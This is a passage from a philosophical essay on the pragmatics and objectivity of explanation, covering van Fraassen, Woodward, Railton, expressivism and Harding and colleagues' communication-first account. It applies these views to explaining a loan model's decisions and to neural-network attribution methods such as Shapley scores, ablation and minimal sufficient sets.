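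Their example, which Lloyd and Anderson (1993) discuss in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If R is astral influence, the answer could be the positions of the stars and planets. In the same way, we could explain Applicant One's approval by the phase of the moon.

Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, think that Kitcher and Salmon misread van Fraassen. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first limits the candidates, and context then selects among them. Since science doesn't recognise astral influence, we should reject the question about Kennedy instead of looking for the best answer to it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the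 role of context in van Fraassen's theory.

This reply answers the objection about the moon and the stars, but it leaves unclear what makes a factor scientifically relevant. Smoking caused lung cancer long before scientists accepted that it did. If their acceptance makes a factor relevant, smoking was irrelevant to those early cancers. If they accepted the theory because smoking really makes a difference, smoking was already relevant, and relevance is objective in the way Kitcher and Salmon wanted.

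Lloyd and Anderson answer that we can determine which relations are objective only through our theories. In their example, Dick firmly believes that smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer. A tarot reader's word wouldn't justify him in rejecting a request for an explanation in terms of smoking, but a justifiably held scientific theory on which smoking was irrelevant would. This seems right about when Dick is being reasonable, but it doesn't follow that his theory determines what gave anyone cancer. We can learn a room's temperature only through its effects on things like thermometers, but the room has a temperature even when nobody measures it.

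Appealing to accepted science helps even less with neural networks, because there is no settled theory of which components matter. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out. Lloyd and Anderson argue that realists and followers of van Fraassen will reject the same requests, give the same explanations and judge them in the same way, so we can't tell from explanatory practice which side is right. Someone who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes can run the same test without taking a side.

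### Interests choose, the world answers

Several philosophers have tried to give both the world and the asker a role in explanation. In *Probability, explanation, and information*, Railton (1981) imagines an *ideal explanatory text* for each fact, which Lloyd and Anderson describe as a rigorous and exhaustive explanation that includes the laws involved. Nobody gives the whole text, but a statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about what the text contains, and scientists from different disciplines can fill in different portions. Salmon adopted the idea because it separates relevance from salience. The text contains everything objectively relevant, and people's interests only affect which parts they want to hear.

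We cannot write the ideal text for most facts in science, but we can come close for the output of a neural network, because we have the full trace and can work out what would follow from any intervention. This makes the limits of the idea easy to see. Applicant One's text contains the income, the history and the missing guarantor, so both loan officers have reported true parts of it. In a large network, the text would also include a unit that lowered the score and a later unit that cancelled the effect. Salmon's account makes relevance independent of our interests, but it also makes a great deal relevant, and choosing what to tell people remains as hard as before.

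For James Woodward, interests instead determine which question we ask, including its contrast class, and the world determines the answer. Relevance is therefore *question-relative*. For example, once we have chosen to compare Applicant One with someone who differs only in lacking the income, we can't also decide that the difference in outcome was due to the history.

In *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, Wayne denies that a fully specified question always has a single correct answer. His best example is the study of gravitational waves from pairs of black holes or neutron stars that spiral into each other. The traditional method approximates Einstein's equations in stages. A newer method, introduced in 2006, borrows techniques from quantum field theory and uses assumptions that are physically impossible in Einstein's theory. Within months, it reproduced results that had taken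 years with the older method.

Wayne had argued that the newer models predict the waves without explaining them, because they have the wrong connection to Einstein's theory. He now thinks this was too narrow. The same techniques work in many other fields, so the models give physicists a unified understanding, and a community that values such understanding can rightly count them as explanatory. He adds three limits so that a community can't count just anything as explanatory. Only established aims of science, such as prediction, intervention and understanding, may affect what counts as explanatory. An explanation must be consistent with the mathematics and empirical content of the relevant theory. And its content must actually serve the aim, whether or not the community thinks it does.

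A defender of Woodward could reply that the two groups of physicists are asking different questions. One wants to know how the waves follow from Einstein's equations, and the other wants to know what the waves have in common with other systems. This is plausible, but we need to state in advance what a fully specified question includes. Otherwise, whenever two good answers remained, we could say that the question hadn't been fully specified, which would make the view true by definition.

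Another option is to accept that many explanations are true while denying that their truth varies with context. In *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?*, Carroll (2020) argues against the popular claims that an explanation's truth depends on a relevance relation selected by context and that it depends on a contrast selected by context. A pluralist can use this to say that both loan officers' explanations were true and would be true in any conversation. Context would affect only which one was worth mentioning. David Lewis treated the icy road and the drunk driver this way.

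This pluralism fits sentences such as "the model approved the application partly because of the income", but it is harder to apply to a score. Income scores 1 against one reference applicant and 1/2 against another, so the claim that its score is 1/2 isn't true or false until we know which comparison it describes. People who publish scores therefore have to state the comparison, even if ordinary speakers can leave it out.

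### Does physics single out any causes?

In 1912 Bertrand Russell argued that advanced sciences have no use for the notion of a cause. Neo-Russellians, including Hartry Field, use a related argument to question whether anything smaller than an event's whole past is objectively relevant to it:

1. The fundamental laws of physics relate the complete state of one region to what happens later.
2. To guarantee an event, we need everything in its past that could have affected it by a signal no faster than light. Anything we left out might have interfered.
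3. The laws don't mark any smaller part of this past as the causes.
4. So when we call one part relevant and another irrelevant, the division comes from us.

If this is right, the throwing of the rock is as relevant to the window staying intact as the catch, and scientists who cite only the catch are selecting among relevant causes to suit human purposes. Applicant One's postcode, and even the weather on the day of the application, would be as relevant to the approval as their income.

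The argument seems right that nothing in physics requires us to describe a computer in terms of the fields on a loan form. But once we use that description, the output changes when we change Applicant One's income and stays the same when we change the postcode, whatever our interests are. Engineers also build digital chips so that many slightly different voltages count as the same bit. Most small physical differences in a computer's past therefore don't affect its output, which is why the same program gives the same answer on a warm day and a cold one. Physical facts determine which factors are relevant, given a description that people chose.

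Someone who accepts the neo-Russellian argument can still keep our ordinary judgments by denying that they describe a relation in nature. Expressivists in ethics, such as Allan Gibbard, hold that a person who calls murder wrong is expressing acceptance of norms that forbid murder, not reporting a moral property. An expressivist about explanation treats relevance the same way, holding that a person who says the income explains the approval is expressing acceptance of norms that permit this answer.

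Expressivism doesn't have to make relevance a matter of taste. Under our norms, believing that a cause is relevant doesn't make it relevant. For example, we hold that the postcode wouldn't explain the approval even if everyone at the lender thought it did. Expressivists can also make sense of error. A scientist who admits that an explanation may be wrong is allowing that better norms might reject it. On one version of the view, norms are better when they help us predict and control things, so we were right to stop explaining falling stones by their goals.

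Expressivism avoids the dispute between Hempel and Skow because it doesn't need a hidden fact about whether laws are reasons. For a model's output, though, its account is close to Woodward's. Norms of explanation that serve an auditor may serve an applicant badly, so we must specify a purpose before calling one set better. Given a purpose, one set is better because some interventions change the output and others don't, and a realist would call that difference causal relevance.

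### Explaining something to someone

None of these views provides a way to choose between two true explanations for a particular person. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, try to calculate which one to give. They apply their method to a car crash that van Fraassen also discussed. A doctor gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister blames the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder blames the brakes, and a town planner blames tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen thinks the relevance relation changes from speaker to speaker. Harding and colleagues think all four cite parts of one causal model, and that the best part to cite depends on what the listener has to decide.

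Their account has these parts:

- The listener assigns probabilities to various causal situations that might be the real one.
- The listener has a choice to make, and each action brings a reward that depends on the real situation.
- "P because A" is true only if A is an actual cause of P.
- The speaker knows the real situation and chooses the statement that will help the listener most, allowing for the effort of producing and understanding it.
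- The listener takes into account that the speaker chose this statement over others.

An explanation's goodness is how much hearing it increases the reward the listener can expect in the real situation. A true explanation can therefore be worthless or even harmful.

Suppose Applicant One is considering leaving a secure job and will have to reapply for the loan next year. The applicant thinks it equally likely that a clean history is enough and that the lender also requires income. Leaving the job would be worth 2 if history is enough and −1 if it isn't, and staying is worth 0. Without an explanation, the applicant expects to gain 1/2 by leaving, so leaves, and ends up with −1 because the lender does require income.

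If the lender says "because you had a sufficient income", the applicant learns that income matters, stays in the job and gets 0 instead of −1, so the explanation was worth 1. If the lender says "because you had a clean history", which is also true, the applicant still leaves, so that explanation was worth 0. The formulas for causal selection all ranked the history higher because clean histories were rarer, and they don't include what this applicant is about to do.

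When the speaker knows nothing about the listener's plans, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change such outcomes in general. They measure how often changing a factor would change the result across ordinary cases. In our earlier example, 90% of applicants have sufficient income, 20% have a clean history and 10% have a guarantor. Changing the history would change the decision for 81% of applicants, while changing the income would do so for only 18%, so the history is the more useful cause to cite to a listener whose plans are unknown.

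The account requires "because" to name an actual cause. This meets Kitcher and Salmon's objection, since it excludes the stars even when someone is interested in them. But the account also faces the problems of defining an actual cause. Harding and colleagues need a definition that counts each of two sufficient causes as a cause, whereas Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition counts each of Applicant Two's features as only part of a cause.

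One of Harding and colleagues' examples is less convincing than it looks. After a thatched house burns down in a drought, a neighbour named Bob asks why, because he is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. They argue that hearing about the thatch helps Bob more than hearing about the drought. But with the probabilities and rewards they give him, replacing the roof is already the better choice, and it remains so whichever cause he hears about. Mentioning the thatch helps him only if he sometimes picks the worse option, which their model allows.

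A more serious limit is that they assume a perfectly cooperative speaker. A lender may not want a customer to find grounds for a complaint. We can still use their measure to work out which explanation would have helped the customer, but the customer can't infer much from the lender's choice of words.

Strevens could accept all of this and reply that it concerns how to communicate explanations, not what explains the approval. The dispute is then partly about the word "explanation", because both sides agree that income and history caused the approval and that an applicant about to leave a job should hear about the income.

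### The choices behind a score or a minimal set

Woodward's view needs a list of what a complete question includes. The methods for explaining models provide one, because a program can't return a score or a minimal set until someone has settled each of the following:

| Choice | One option | Another option | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output description | The larger loan model's score was above 0.5: few activations may matter | Its score was exactly 0.83: nearly all may matter | The asker, from the outputs that the design provides |
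| Variables | Separate fields for income and history: cite two features | One field, "passed our credit check": cite one | The design, for inputs; the researcher, for internal parts |
| Range of alternatives | Any income: cite income and history | Only incomes within €5,000 of the real one: cite history | The asker, guided by which cases can occur |
| Contrast | An applicant who lacked only the income: income gets all the credit | An applicant who lacked only the clean history: history gets it all | The asker |
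| Stopping rule | Stop when the other features can't change the output: income and history together | Stop when some change reverses it: either one | The asker's purpose |

The asker settles much of what is relevant, but can still make mistakes. Van Fraassen points out that a why-question doesn't arise unless, as far as we know, its topic is true and the alternatives are false. Someone who asks why the model approved Applicant One and declined Applicant Two has made a factual error, since it approved both. A program may still return numbers. When we used Applicant Two as the reference, every score was 0, and a user who thought Applicant Two had been declined could take this to mean that nothing mattered.

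A true description of the output can also be the wrong one to explain. For example, an applicant might ask why they were approved, and the lender might explain why they received their exact score.

Philosophers have argued most about the choice of variables. Woodward defines causes relative to a set of variables, and Strevens objected that what causes what would then depend on our perspective. Woodward replied that adding variables may reveal new causes, or show that a direct cause works through an intermediate step, but never removes a cause already found. Popa (2016), in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, argues that the agent's choice of variables still helps determine which causal claims are true. She thinks we should settle for a weaker objectivity, on which the truth of causal claims doesn't vary with what particular people want or can do.

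Popa is right that the choice of variables matters, but a fact can be relative to something without being up to us. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground, and we can measure either one and get it wrong. Woodward's reply, however, concerns what can affect the output in general and doesn't carry over to the actual causes of one output. When we added variables for the two routes through a loan program that stops early, the guarantor was no longer part of any cause of Applicant Two's approval. The smaller set of variables had left out a fact about how the program ran. So a set of variables can be wrong for a given purpose, and looking inside the program can show this.

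Input variables are easier to identify than internal ones, because the form lists them. Researchers choose whether to describe a network's internal parts as neurons, readable units or new axes that mix many neurons. They can test some of these choices, for example by checking whether a coarse variable screens off the details beneath it.

Woodward says that the choice also reflects which possibilities we take seriously, guided by facts about how the world works. The same is true of the range of alternatives. A hospital that wants to know how its model treats real patients would be wrong to include pregnant men among the alternatives. A range can also be too narrow. If Applicant One may lose the whole €41,000 salary, an explanation that varies income by only €5,000 will omit the fact the applicant needs.

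The stopping rule depends most on the explanation's purpose, because the truth table supports every option equally well. An applicant who wants to know what would keep the approval safe needs a sufficient set of causes, while one who wants to know what would overturn it needs the contrastive causes. We can still criticise the choice of rule. A lender that tells Applicant One only "your clean history" has stopped too early for someone who might lose a job, whatever rule its software follows.

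### What people can still disagree about

Many conflicts between methods disappear once the explainer specifies what to compare against and where to stop citing causes. Two methods that make these choices differently can give different results and both be correct. Interventional and conditional Shapley scores use different alternatives for the absent features. Zero and mean ablation compare a component's activation with different values. If one loan officer cites a sufficient set of causes and another cites a contrastive set, they have stopped in different places.

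Explanations can still be wrong, however. Popular tools only approximate the scores they report, and two programs with the same settings can give different numbers because one has sampled too few cases. The scores have correct values, and more computation will bring the estimates closer to them. Researchers can also disagree about what a network computes, as when two groups propose inconsistent mechanisms or one claims that a dormant pathway produced the output. They need further interventions on the network to settle the disagreement, and one group may be wrong.

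Other differences remain after everyone has calculated correctly. For example, when a function outputs the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients and Shapley's method can divide the credit differently, even with the same function and baseline. They differ only in how they divide the effect that the two numbers produce together. So anyone who wants a score for each cause, and not just a set of causes, also has to choose how to divide the credit. The axioms can guide that choice, but no experiment on the model can show that one division is the true one.

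Minimal sets can also tie. Applicant Two has two sufficient explanations, and the XOR network has circuits of equal size that each reproduce its output. In both cases, a full list of the sufficient sets is complete and correct. Singling out one as *the* explanation requires an added criterion, such as a preference for small sets, and even that can't separate two sets that are mirror images of each other. If a program prints only one of them, neither the model nor the user has determined which one it prints.
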